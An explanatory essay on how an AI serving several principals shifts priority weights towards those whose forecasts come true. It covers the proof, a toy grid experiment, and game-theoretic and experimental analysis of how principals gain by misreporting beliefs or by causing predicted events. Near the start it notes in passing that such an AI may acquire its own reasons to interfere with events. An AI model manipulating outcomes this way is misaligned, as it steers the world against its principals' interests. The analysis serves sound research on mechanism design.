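# Misreported beliefs and steered outcomes when an AI weights people by their forecasts

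## How an AI comes to favour the principal whose forecasts come true

An AI system that acts for several people or organisations, called its *principals*, needs a way to decide how much each of them counts. The usual proposal is to give each principal a *priority weight*, with the weights summing to one. The AI multiplies each principal's expected utility by their weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. Because real principals tend to disagree about what will happen, the AI could instead give more weight to whoever turns out to have forecast events better. Every principal can welcome this arrangement beforehand, because each expects their own forecasts to come true.

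Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that an AI shared by people with different beliefs must in general give more weight to those whose forecasts come true, unless its principals are willing to pass up a policy that some of them would prefer and none would like less. But when weights depend on forecasts, a principal may gain by misreporting a belief or by causing the event they predicted, and the AI may come to have its own reasons to interfere with events. These incentives all follow from one short formula.

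*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) starts from a practical worry about two nations deciding whether to deploy one very powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each builds its own in a hurry, with less time to make it safe. A couple buying a household robot face a milder version of the same choice. The question of whose values a shared AI *ought* to serve is therefore moot until the parties find the terms attractive enough to share one.

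### Fixed weights, for people who agree

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that is still the default basis for aggregating preferences. It assumes that each person, and whoever judges on behalf of the group, ranks prospects (outcomes with probabilities attached) by expected utility. It also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*). It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, which Mongin (1994) writes as u = Σ a_i u_i + b.

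The central step of the argument compares two coin tosses. In one, heads gives two people something they each like and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads rewards only the first person and tails rewards only the second. Each person has an even chance of a reward in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and by Harsanyi's condition the group must be indifferent too. The value of pleasing both people must therefore equal the value of pleasing the first plus the value of pleasing the second.

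If the second person instead thinks tails has a 90% chance, that person prefers the second toss, the first person is still indifferent, and the equation no longer follows. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out that Harsanyi's framework assumes people agree on the probabilities of every lottery and differ only in what they want. They call this "rather restrictive", which seems fair, since many political disagreements are about which policies will work. Economists who tried to extend the theorem to people with different beliefs, beginning with Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, reached impossibility results. A group that respects every unanimous preference and gives nobody sole control over its choices cannot in general also behave like one rational person with one set of beliefs and wants.

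### Betting on a cake

An example from Critch and Russell shows what goes wrong for an AI with fixed weights. Alice and Bob have a robot that will soon receive a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or split it. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about what it will be. Alice assigns a 90% probability to red and 10% to green, and Bob does the reverse. These probabilities, held before the robot starts to observe and act, are their *priors*.

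The obvious policy is to split the cake whatever its colour, which gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Alternatively, the robot can give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27 by his own probabilities, so both prefer this policy to splitting the cake.

The bet is *Pareto-optimal in advance*, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them and worse for neither when each judges by their own beliefs beforehand. The last condition matters because Alice's 27 and Bob's 27 come from incompatible beliefs about the cake's colour, and nobody with a single view of it would arrive at both numbers.

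No fixed weights will make the robot carry out this policy. Suppose Alice has weight r and Bob has 1 − r, and the robot looks at the cake and then maximises the weighted sum. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20 whatever r is. These scores don't depend on the cake's colour, so the colour doesn't affect what the robot does.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
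|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed, between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed, above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Shifts with the colour | Red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 |

When r is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob tie at 20, so the robot could let the colour break the tie. Even then, Alice never gets more than half a cake, so she expects at most 20. The case of r = 2/3 is the same with the names exchanged.

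In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Critch explained why anyone should insist on the extra 7. Each party to a negotiation has a fallback, the thing they will do if the talks fail, and nobody else knows for certain how good it is. A plan that leaves out a possible improvement may needlessly fall short of somebody's fallback. If Alice thought she could get 24 from a robot of her own, she would reject an agreement to split the cake but accept the bet.

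### The theorem and its proof

The general result replaces the fixed weights with moving ones. A policy is Pareto-optimal in advance exactly when there are positive starting weights w_1 and w_2 such that the AI, at every step, picks the action that maximises

w_1 × P_1(observations given actions) × E_1[U_1] + w_2 × P_2(observations given actions) × E_2[U_2]

Here P_j(observations given actions) is the probability that principal j's prior gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the AI's actions, because those actions affect what it observes. E_j[U_j] is the utility that principal j would expect from the action under consideration, based on j's beliefs after the same observations. The formula extends to more than two principals.

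This method differs from Harsanyi's in two ways. The AI uses Alice's beliefs to work out what is good for Alice, and Bob's to work out what is good for Bob, so it never has to merge their beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what happened. Rescaling the weights to sum to one doesn't change the AI's choices, and we can call the rescaled version the *Bayesian weight update*.

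In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the robot sees that the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all. The same bet results from any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. If she starts at 0.9, a green cake only makes their weights equal, and the robot splits it. The result also depends on how strongly they disagree. If each had been only 60% sure, the bet would have been worth 18 to each, less than the 20 from a guaranteed half, and with updated weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the robot would correctly have split the cake.

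The proof has three simple steps, and the first is geometric. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Alice's expected utility (by her beliefs) on one axis and Bob's (by his) on the other. The AI can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies and then follow the chosen one throughout, so any point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable, and the achievable region is a convex polygon. A policy that is Pareto-optimal in advance lies on the polygon's upper-right edge, and every point on that edge maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. The weights in that sum are w_1 and w_2. They are fixed, but they apply to what each principal expected at the very start. The fixed-weight robot went wrong by applying its weights to expectations formed after looking at the cake.

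The second step is to imagine that, before anything else happens, a coin the AI cannot see lands on "1" with probability w_1 and on "2" with probability w_2. If it lands on 1, the world works as principal 1 thinks it does and the AI's payoff is U_1. If it lands on 2, the world works as principal 2 thinks it does and the payoff is U_2. The AI's expected payoff from any policy is then w_1 times the payoff principal 1 expects plus w_2 times the payoff principal 2 expects, which is the sum from the first step. Serving two principals who disagree is therefore equivalent to a single decision problem in which the AI does not know whose model is right.

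The third step is to solve that problem. The decision-maker cannot see the coin, so it updates on the evidence by Bayes' rule. Given what has happened, the probability that the coin landed on j is proportional to w_j × P_j(observations given actions). At each point, the best action maximises expected payoff under those updated probabilities, which gives the formula above.

So the priority weights are, mathematically, posterior probabilities. In the imaginary world, the coin fixes both how things work and what is worth having, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. In the real world the two are separate, and Alice's being right about the colour of a cake is no reason to think it is better for her to get the cake. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, call the result "a little counterintuitive" because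 the AI must attend more to what the better forecaster wants, as well as sensibly relying more on that forecaster's predictions.

When the principals have the same beliefs, P_1 and P_2 are always equal, so the weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is therefore a special case.

Small errors add up under this rule because the AI multiplies the probabilities together. Suppose an event happens on 60% of days, one principal puts it at 60% and the other at 50%, and they start with equal weights. After 100 typical days the second principal's weight is down to about 12%, and after 500 it is below one in 20,000, even though 50% was a reasonable forecast. A principal who gives probability zero to something that then happens loses all their weight immediately and permanently, because zero multiplied by any later probability is still zero.

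Economists had found related results earlier. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, showed for a special case that a syndicate with a Pareto-optimal policy acts like one individual whose probabilities combine the members'. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, consumers' beliefs and patience determine which of them survive in the long run and which dwindle to nothing. Critch suggested to Filan that the theorem did not appear until 2017 because people who study disagreement look at static situations, while people who study sequential decisions ignore disagreement. This slightly understates what the economists had done, though they were not writing about a machine that acts on the world and observes the results.

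### An early experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues also built a small AI of this kind and observed it in FrozenLake, a standard toy environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. They put two goals on the grid. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move goes where the agent intends. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery, so that one move in five lands the agent on a different neighbouring square from the one it intended.

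In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner, but after eight clean moves in a row it turned downwards at the ninth frame and went to goal 1. Principal 1 gave each clean move probability 1 and principal 2 gave it 0.8, so each one multiplied the odds in principal 1's favour by 1.25, and all eight together multiplied them by about six. In the second run, the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given slipping probability 0, so the weight on its goal fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

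At each point along both routes, the researchers then ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's own model to estimate how much reward that principal still expected. In the first run, principal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned away at frame 9, after which the estimate dropped sharply. In the second, principal 1 lost hope after one move. The researchers were concerned that a party who sees the weights moving against them may want to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell had made the same point about contracts. The bets implicit in a contract make it easier to sign only if the parties will still honour it after one of them has lost.

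The experiment provides modest evidence. It confirms that software that solves the merged decision problem behaves as the algebra requires on one small grid. The two "principals" were fixed models written by the researchers, so they could neither lie about their beliefs nor affect the ice. There was also little follow-up. Critch told Filan in 2020 that scattered individuals had shown interest but no group had taken up the problem.

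### Whether unanimity is reason enough

Alice and Bob both prefer the cake bet to an even split, but they cannot both be right. Let q be the true chance that the cake is red. On average, the bet gives Alice 30q and Bob 30(1 − q), a total of 30. Splitting the cake gives them a total of 40, so whatever q is, at least one of them would do better on average with half a cake.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this observation into a test. A deal passes if everyone it affects prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief, which need not be one that any of them holds. The cake bet fails, but many deals between people who disagree pass. In one of their examples, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but will not risk her own $1 million on it, while an investor gives it only 30% but can afford to lose the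 money. Funding the company in return for half the profit suits both of them at either probability, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement.

Philosophers and economists call agreement of the first sort spurious unanimity. Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that a shared preference resting on conflicting reasons gives an outside observer no ground for endorsing it. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues (2004), two gentlemen agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. A rule that honours every unanimous preference has to approve of the duel. The debate continues, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces the impossibility theorems about groups with different beliefs to the same problem.

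This is a strong objection to treating the bet as good for Alice and Bob. It is a weaker objection to Critch's case for building the AI, which depends on what people will sign. Critch was careful not to claim more, and told Filan that the result is "not normative" and is partly a negative result, because many bad outcomes follow from the dynamics it describes. The AI settles a small bet between its principals at every time step, indefinitely, and a principal with inaccurate beliefs loses influence each time. Critch used the interview itself as an example. If the host knew that the recording software protected people's privacy poorly and the guest did not, the guest would agree to take part and would later be worse off because of the mistaken belief that led them to agree.

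Critch described this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and did not claim to know where the balance lies. The worst outcome Critch could foresee from the paper was that somebody would simply run the formula, and that the principals would all be delighted at the start but some would end up badly hurt. One remedy is to have the principals share what they know before the AI starts work. It makes sense to leave people's preferences alone, but new information can improve their beliefs, and the paper has no mechanism for that. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), a reviewer doubted that human principals would accept the scheme, since people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

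### What the theorem takes for granted

Everything so far depends on the AI knowing what its principals believe. The theorem takes their priors, P_1 and P_2, as inputs, and Critch and Russell assume that the principals have *common knowledge* of these priors, meaning that each knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. They call this assumption critical because people who bargain learn from each other's disagreement, not because of any concern about honesty. The theorem applies only once that learning has ended and no further exchange, with or without the AI's help, would remove the remaining differences.

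Critch later doubted whether people ever reach that state. Robert Aumann proved that people who start from a common prior, and who have common knowledge of each other's current opinions, cannot disagree. Critch accepted that priors differ, given how differently people grow up, but he doubted that people have common knowledge of their disagreements. Two people may argue about privacy until they arrive at a definite prediction, such as whether those who lack it will be distressed, and then go home without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". Critch told Filan that, in his experience, a disagreement that looks persistent always turns out on longer discussion to involve some confusion or missing information.

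The assumption that everyone already knows what Alice believes also leaves her nothing to misreport. An actual AI would have to learn her prior, most likely from Alice herself, and she would know how the AI would use it. One NeurIPS reviewer liked the rule because it rewards principals for supplying a model that explains the observations well, and thought that this "eliminates the problem of cheating". Another objected that principals may not want to reveal their beliefs, or may be unable to state them precisely enough. The first reviewer conflates a report that predicts well with one that benefits the person making it. With some choices of numbers in the cake example, Alice can do better by stating a probability that she does not hold.

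The problem setup also assumes that the principals choose a policy, the AI carries it out, and the principals play no further part. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals "usually continue to exist in their agents' environments", but leave this as a separate technical challenge for later work. This is a large omission, because a principal who can still act could make his own forecast come true. If Bob has staked his share on green and can get into the kitchen before the robot does, he could use food colouring to produce the result he predicted.

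In the interview, Filan suggested that familiar institutions such as the stock market already reward people for what they know, and that these institutions seem to work and to last. Critch, who had once worked in finance, agreed that the market does some good, but said that it gives a lot of resources to whoever predicts it best and that people have revolted against it, as in Occupy Wall Street. Filan then worried that an AI system that literally rewarded people for knowing things "would reward some kind of insider trading or fooling others", and that the situation would not be stable. Critch agreed, and added that the paper does not really address this problem.

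## When misreporting a belief pays

If the AI has to ask Alice for her prior, whether she gains by lying depends on what she wants the weight for, how much she already has and what Bob will say. Her best lie can be to overstate her confidence or to understate it.

### Alice claims to be unsure

Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and that Bob truthfully reports a 90% probability of green. Alice is 90% sure of red but reports 50%. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies her weight by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.1, and after rescaling the weights are 0.83 and 0.17. Alice gets the whole cake because her weight is above two-thirds. If the cake is green, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.9, and her weight falls to 0.36. The robot then splits the cake, because her weight is still just above the one-third below which Bob would get it all. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while honesty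 would have given her 27.

The lie works because extra weight helps Alice only when it takes her past one of those two thresholds. If she is honest, a red cake leaves her with a weight of 0.9, which is far more than she needs, and a green cake leaves her with 0.1, which gets her nothing. If she claims to be unsure, she gives up weight she doesn't need when the cake is red and has enough to get half the cake when it is green. Any report between 20% and 55% red has the same effect. Above 55% she loses her half of the green cake, and below 20% she loses half of the red one.

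By his own beliefs, Bob now expects only 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than the 27 he agreed to and less than the 20 he would get if the robot always split the cake. The robot can't detect the lie, because its policy is Pareto-optimal in advance according to the beliefs that Alice and Bob reported. The policy is also Pareto-optimal according to their true beliefs, because an honest Alice with a starting weight of 0.9 would have received the same cake. So the lie wastes nothing in this case, but it gives Alice more control over the robot than Bob agreed to.

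Bob can do the same. The table shows what each of them expects, by their own true beliefs, when each reports either the truth or 50%.

| | Bob says 90% green | Bob says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says 90% red | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice says 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Alice does better by saying 50% whichever of the two Bob says, and the same is true of Bob. If both say 50%, the colour of the cake never shifts their weights and the robot always splits the cake. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with the 20 that the bet was supposed to improve on.

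Lying about the cake does Alice no later harm, because nothing else she cares about depends on its colour. Critch and Russell give a purer example, a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Other lies can hurt the principal who tells them, because the AI also uses each principal's stated beliefs to work out what is good for that principal. In the frozen-lake experiment, if a principal had falsely denied that the ice was slippery, the agent would have planned its route to that principal's goal as if it could not slip. So principals have some reason to be honest about beliefs that will guide later decisions. They have no such reason to be honest about incidental events, and an AI that observes the world all day will see many of them.

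### Wanting as much weight as possible

Alice could find her best lie because she knew what the robot would do at every weight. A principal who shares an AI for years can't know that, and may want as much weight as possible. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied experts in this position. A decision maker gives each expert a weight, collects their forecasts and updates the weights when the outcome is known. Each expert picks the report that will leave them with the most weight.

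For a single event and the Bayesian weight update, the best report takes only a few lines to find. A principal with weight w believes that the event has probability P, and reports R. A rival has the remaining weight, 1 − w, and forecasts Q. If the event occurs, the principal's new weight is

w × R / (w × R + (1 − w) × Q)

If the event does not occur, the new weight is the same expression with 1 − R in place of R and 1 − Q in place of Q. The denominator of the original fraction is the *mixture forecast*, M, which is the average of the principals' forecasts weighted by priority.

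Raising R slightly increases the principal's weight if the event occurs, at a rate of w(1 − w)Q / M². It reduces their weight if the event does not occur, at a rate of w(1 − w)(1 − Q) / (1 − M)². The principal thinks the first case has probability P and the second 1 − P. At the best report the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens when

M / (1 − M) = √(P × Q) / √((1 − P) × (1 − Q))

The mixture forecast M is proportional to the square root of P × Q. The principal reaches this target by reporting R = (M − (1 − w) × Q) / w. If this value is more than 1, the principal's best option is to report certainty.

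The target lies between the principal's belief and the rival's forecast, and close to halfway when the two are not far apart. If the principal's weight is small, an honest report hardly moves the mixture away from the rival's forecast, so the principal exaggerates. If the weight is large, an honest report takes the mixture past the target, so the principal moves their report towards the rival's forecast.

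Take a principal who believes the event is 60% likely and a rival who says 50%. The target for the mixture is then 0.5505.

| Principal's weight | Best report | Expected weight if they give it | Expected weight if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.258 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 0.901 | 0.900 |

Honesty increases the principal's expected weight in every row, because everybody expects to be proved right. Lying increases it further, but only the weakest principal gains much. At equal weights the best report is 60.1%, which is practically honest, but this is partly because the disagreement is small. If the principal is 90% sure and the rival still says 50%, the best report at equal weights is 100%.

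A weak principal reports an extreme forecast because their report barely affects the mixture. Their new weight is then almost a linear function of their report, so it is highest at one end of the range. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, found the same effect in a standard learning algorithm that cuts an expert's weight in proportion to the gap between forecast and outcome. An expert who believes an event has a 49% chance does best to report 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, the algorithm receives forecasts of 0 and 100% and has to break the tie arbitrarily, although the experts' true beliefs average about 75%.

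A weak principal exaggerates their disagreement with the rival, which can make them sound less confident than they are. Suppose that the principal believes 60%, the rival says 80% and the principal's weight is 0.3. The principal's best report is then 50%. An AI that checked only for overconfident forecasts would miss this lie.

These figures also assume there is only one event. If there are more, a principal who reports certainty and turns out to be wrong loses all influence over the later ones too. If the principal with a weight of 0.1 knows that a second, independent event will follow, and that its own belief and the rival forecast will be the same as for the first, its best first report drops from 100% to about 85%, which still overstates its belief.

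### What the weight is worth

Some principals will care more about keeping a little influence than about gaining a lot. A small country that shares an AI with a large one might accept a minor role but dread having no say at all. One way to model this is to let the benefit be the logarithm of the principal's weight, so that halving the weight always hurts as much as doubling it helps. The best report then satisfies

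R × M / ((1 − R) × (1 − M)) = P × Q / ((1 − P) × (1 − Q))

When w is close to zero, M is practically equal to Q, so the two cancel and leave R equal to P. Principals with the least weight therefore report honestly. At any larger weight, the best report lies between the principal's own belief and the rival's forecast. If the principal believes 60% and the rival forecasts 50%, the best report is 59% at a weight of 0.1, 57% at 0.5 and 55% at 0.9. This principal never exaggerates, and would never report certainty because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

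The pull towards the rival comes from the rescaling. The logarithm of a principal's new weight is the logarithm of the probability the principal gave to the actual outcome, minus the logarithm of the probability the mixture gave it, plus a constant. The first term alone would make honesty the best choice. But a heavily weighted principal's forecast makes up most of the mixture, so a bold forecast that comes true mainly raises the mixture's probability, which the AI compares it with. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all the scores. The total can vary with the outcome, so a score that rewards honesty on its own no longer does so after the division, and forecasters lean towards the less likely outcomes.

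Bayarri and DeGroot identified the only utility functions for which an honest report is always best. The logarithm of the *odds*, meaning the principal's weight divided by everybody else's, has this property. If the event occurs, the update multiplies those odds by R/Q, and the logarithm turns this ratio into separate terms for the principal and the rival. The part of the expected utility that the principal controls is then P × log R + (1 − P) × log(1 − R), which is highest when R equals P. But it would be strange for a principal to value weight this way, because they would be as pleased to go from 99% to 99.9% as from 50% to 91%, even though an AI that gives them 99% of the weight already does nearly everything they ask.

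At the other extreme, only the top forecaster may get anything. If the robot cannot cut the cake and the starting weights are equal, it gives the whole cake to whoever put the higher probability on the actual colour. Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest with this structure, in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and the other believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report anything above 0.9, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their scores and beating a rival. They showed that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards zero or one, which can make forecasters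 look overconfident when their real beliefs are well calibrated.

So principals are most likely to overstate their differences with others when they have little weight and want more, or when they need to come first. Those who already have most of the weight, or who fear losing influence more than they hope to gain it, will tend to understate their differences. Alice's lie about the cake fits neither pattern, because she told it to get the exact weights at which the robot changes its decision.

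This variety makes it hard for the AI to undo the lies. A fixed discount on everyone's confidence would correct some reports and make others worse. Lichtendahl and Winkler found that a decision maker who adjusts appropriately for the misreporting can still be well calibrated, but an AI using the Bayesian weight update would face two further difficulties. First, different beliefs can lead to the same report. Among principals with a weight of 0.1 who want to maximize their expected weight and face a rival at 50%, everyone whose belief is 60% or higher reports 100%, so the AI cannot recover from the report whether a principal believed 60% or 95%. Second, the AI would presumably use its corrected forecasts to set the weights. Principals who expected this would choose their reports with the correction in mind, so the AI would need a new correction.

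### What a liar has to know

These lies all depend on the rival's forecast, and if Alice misjudges Bob, she can end up worse off than if she had told the truth. Suppose Bob is only 60% sure of green and says so. If Alice is honest, she still gets all of a red cake and none of a green one, and expects 27. If she says 50%, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour and she gets 20, so the lie that gained her 2 when Bob was confident now loses her 7. If she cannot tell whether Bob is confident or hesitant, she should lie only if she is more than 7/9 (about 78%) sure that he is confident. More generally, she can get all of a red cake and half of a green one only if Bob claims to be more than two-thirds sure of green.

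Here, principals therefore have less reason to misreport their beliefs when they are unsure of each other's priors. Critch and Russell assume that everyone knows everyone else's prior, which removes this protection against misreporting. Sealed reports would restore some of it.

How much misreporting helps a principal who only wants weight depends on how much weight they already have. Suppose the principal believes an event is 60% likely and thinks the rival is equally likely to report 50% or 70%, regardless of the outcome. With a weight of 0.9, the principal would report 56% if they knew the rival would report 50%, and 65% if they knew the rival would report 70%. If they don't know which, the incentives to report lower and higher almost cancel, and the best report is 60.1%.

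A principal with a weight of one in a thousand should report 0%, claiming to be certain that an event they consider likely will not happen. If the rival says 70% and the event does not occur, the principal's weight more than triples. They expect to lose all of it 60% of the time, but on average they do slightly better than with any other report. Uncertainty changes which false report is best for this principal, and honesty isn't a safe default for somebody who cares only about the average.

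Adding more principals is unlikely to discourage misreporting. The rivals enter the formula only through the weighted average of their forecasts, so a liar has to guess only one number for each event, however many rivals there are. An average of many forecasts is usually easier to guess than any one of them. Each principal also has less weight when more of them share the AI, and low weight makes exaggeration worthwhile. For example, if ten principals have equal weights and nine of them forecast 50% on average, the tenth, who believes 60%, does best by claiming certainty.

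Rivals may also know something about the event. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose payment is a score that normally rewards honesty, multiplied by a rival's forecast. Multiplying by a fixed number would not change the forecaster's best report. But if the forecaster believes the rival always knows the answer, they expect no payment when the event doesn't happen, so they can ignore that case and report 100% whatever their own opinion. A similar problem can arise with the Bayesian weight update, because the weight a report earns depends on the rival's forecast. Critch and Russell avoid the problem by assuming that the principals have already learned all they can from each other's opinions.

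Forecasters sometimes put real effort into guessing what their rivals will say. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, runs an annual competition to predict the results of the main US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, the 2017 winner, told Kaggle about using one model to estimate each team's chance of winning each game and another to estimate what the other contestants were likely to submit. Landgraf then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, where the prizes were. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organisers of such a contest get forecasts designed to win it, and that forecasters put effort into studying each other that they could have put into studying the event.

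### How people behave when they compete for influence

These calculations show what a principal should do to gain weight, but people may not do it. The closest evidence comes from the experiments in Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), in which advisers tried to sell their advice to customers. In one experiment several advisers competed for buyers, and in another each adviser was paired with a customer. The advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, and this was also true in a third experiment, where some advisers were better than others. So buyers rewarded exaggeration, as the weight update does for weak principals, although the buyers used their own judgment rather than a formula.

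Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, studied a setting much closer to the AI's rule. They took from Bayarri and DeGroot's model the prediction that advisers with little influence should overstate their confidence and advisers with a lot should understate it. In their game, a client looks for a coin hidden in a black or a white urn. At the start of each round, the client picks one of two advisers to follow. Both advisers then see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares shows the probability that the coin is in the black urn. Each adviser recommends an urn and states their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The client opens the urn that the chosen adviser recommended, and everyone sees what is inside.

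About 120 people played as advisers, online, in a laboratory or in a brain scanner, while a computer played the client and the other adviser. The client kept a weight for each adviser. After every round it multiplied each weight by the square of a score for that adviser's latest advice, rescaled the two weights to a fixed total and followed the adviser with the larger weight. The Bayesian weight update also multiplies and rescales the weights. During parts of the game, the researchers made the evidence less reliable for one adviser at a time, so that the client would sometimes switch advisers and each participant would be followed in some rounds and not in others.

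Participants overstated their confidence on average, and did so more when the client was ignoring them than when it was following them. The theory predicts this direction, but the difference was small (about 0.28 standard deviations). In the researchers' fitted model, the general overstatement was 0.67 points, and being chosen reduced it by only about 0.07. Influential advisers therefore still overstated their confidence on average, although the theory predicted they would understate it. About a third of participants did the opposite of what the theory predicts and became more confident when the client chose them. In a later questionnaire that 69 of them answered, people who were more afraid of being judged badly were somewhat more likely to do this.

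The participants who exaggerated most were those whose recent advice had been better than their rival's but whom the client was ignoring anyway. Hertz and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the computer with real people, in 16 groups of one client and two advisers. The best-report formulas do not predict this pattern, because they depend on an adviser's current weight, the adviser's belief and the rival's forecast, and not on whether the adviser feels they deserve more weight.

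Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022), in *Blend in or stand out*, repeated the computerised game online with 65 people and 70 rounds. Advisers again lowered their stated confidence when the client chose them, and more socially anxious advisers adjusted less. In further experiments, anxious advisers tended to give advice that resembled their rival's. Under the Bayesian weight update, matching a rival's forecast leaves both weights unchanged, so an adviser can avoid competing for weight by doing so.

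People also misreport their forecasts when no rival is involved. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite research on American weather forecasting which found that forecasters serving the public may report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. Forecasters who want to please an audience in this way report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe.

The experiments reasonably support the claim that people exaggerate when they compete for influence, and more weakly support the claim that they exaggerate more when they have less influence. They are probably a weaker guide to the size of the problem for a shared AI. Most of the advisers in the urn game received a fixed payment, so they gained only satisfaction from being chosen, and they judged their confidence by feel after seeing a grid for half a second. A government or company with a share in a powerful AI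 would have far more to gain, and could pay somebody like Landgraf to work out the most advantageous report.

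## What no truthful rule can achieve

One way to address this lying is to replace the Bayesian weight update with a truthful rule, meaning one under which no principal can gain by misreporting. For example, the robot could ignore what Alice and Bob say and always split the cake. Finding a truthful rule that also makes good use of the principals' beliefs is much harder, and several theorems limit how well any truthful rule can do this.

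### Why the best-known theorem does not settle it

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, concerns votes between three or more options. As *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) states it, every truthful and Pareto-optimal voting rule that involves no randomness is a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their favourite. An AI with several principals nearly always has more than three plans to choose from, so the theorem seems to rule out anything better than a dictatorship.

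But the theorem assumes that voters might rank the options in any order, and expected-utility maximisers can hold only some rankings of plans. The robot has nine plans for the cake, because it can do one of three things with a red cake and one of three things with a green one. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine plans, but Bahel and Sprumont (2017), in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, count only 96 that an expected-utility maximiser could hold. Somebody who prefers a whole red cake to half a red cake, for instance, must have the same preference about green ones. With fewer possible preferences there are fewer possible lies, so more rules might be truthful.

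### What truthfulness and unanimity force

Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, identified the rules that satisfy two conditions. Each principal reports a probability for every state of the world and a value for every outcome. The AI then picks a plan, which fixes an outcome for each state. The rule must be truthful whatever the other principals report. It must also be *unanimous*, meaning that if every principal ranks the same plan first, the AI chooses that plan. Principals seem unlikely to object to either condition.

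Together, the two conditions force the AI to pick some principal's favourite outcome in every state. It can pick Alice's favourite if the cake is red and Bob's if it is green, but never a compromise that is neither's favourite. Bahel and Sprumont illustrate this with three outcomes, a, b and c. Alice values them at 1, 0.99 and 0, and Bob at 0, 0.99 and 1. Both like b almost as much as their favourite, but no truthful, unanimous rule can choose it in any state.

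What the principals say about probabilities can still affect who gets their way in which state. The AI can divide the states in three ways. It can fix the division beforehand. It can let one principal take whichever event they think most likely from a fixed menu, and leave the remaining states to a second principal. Or it can provisionally give two principals an event each and let them swap if both prefer the other's.

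The swap reproduces the cake bet. Suppose the robot provisionally gives green to Alice and red to Bob. Each thinks the other's colour is likelier, so they swap and each expects 27, as under the Bayesian weight update. Alice cannot gain by claiming to be unsure, because the robot uses only her view of which colour is likelier. However, the robot can no longer split the cake. If each is only 60% sure, they still swap, although both would prefer half a cake. If both are 90% sure of red, Bob refuses to swap, so he expects 27 and Alice expects 3.

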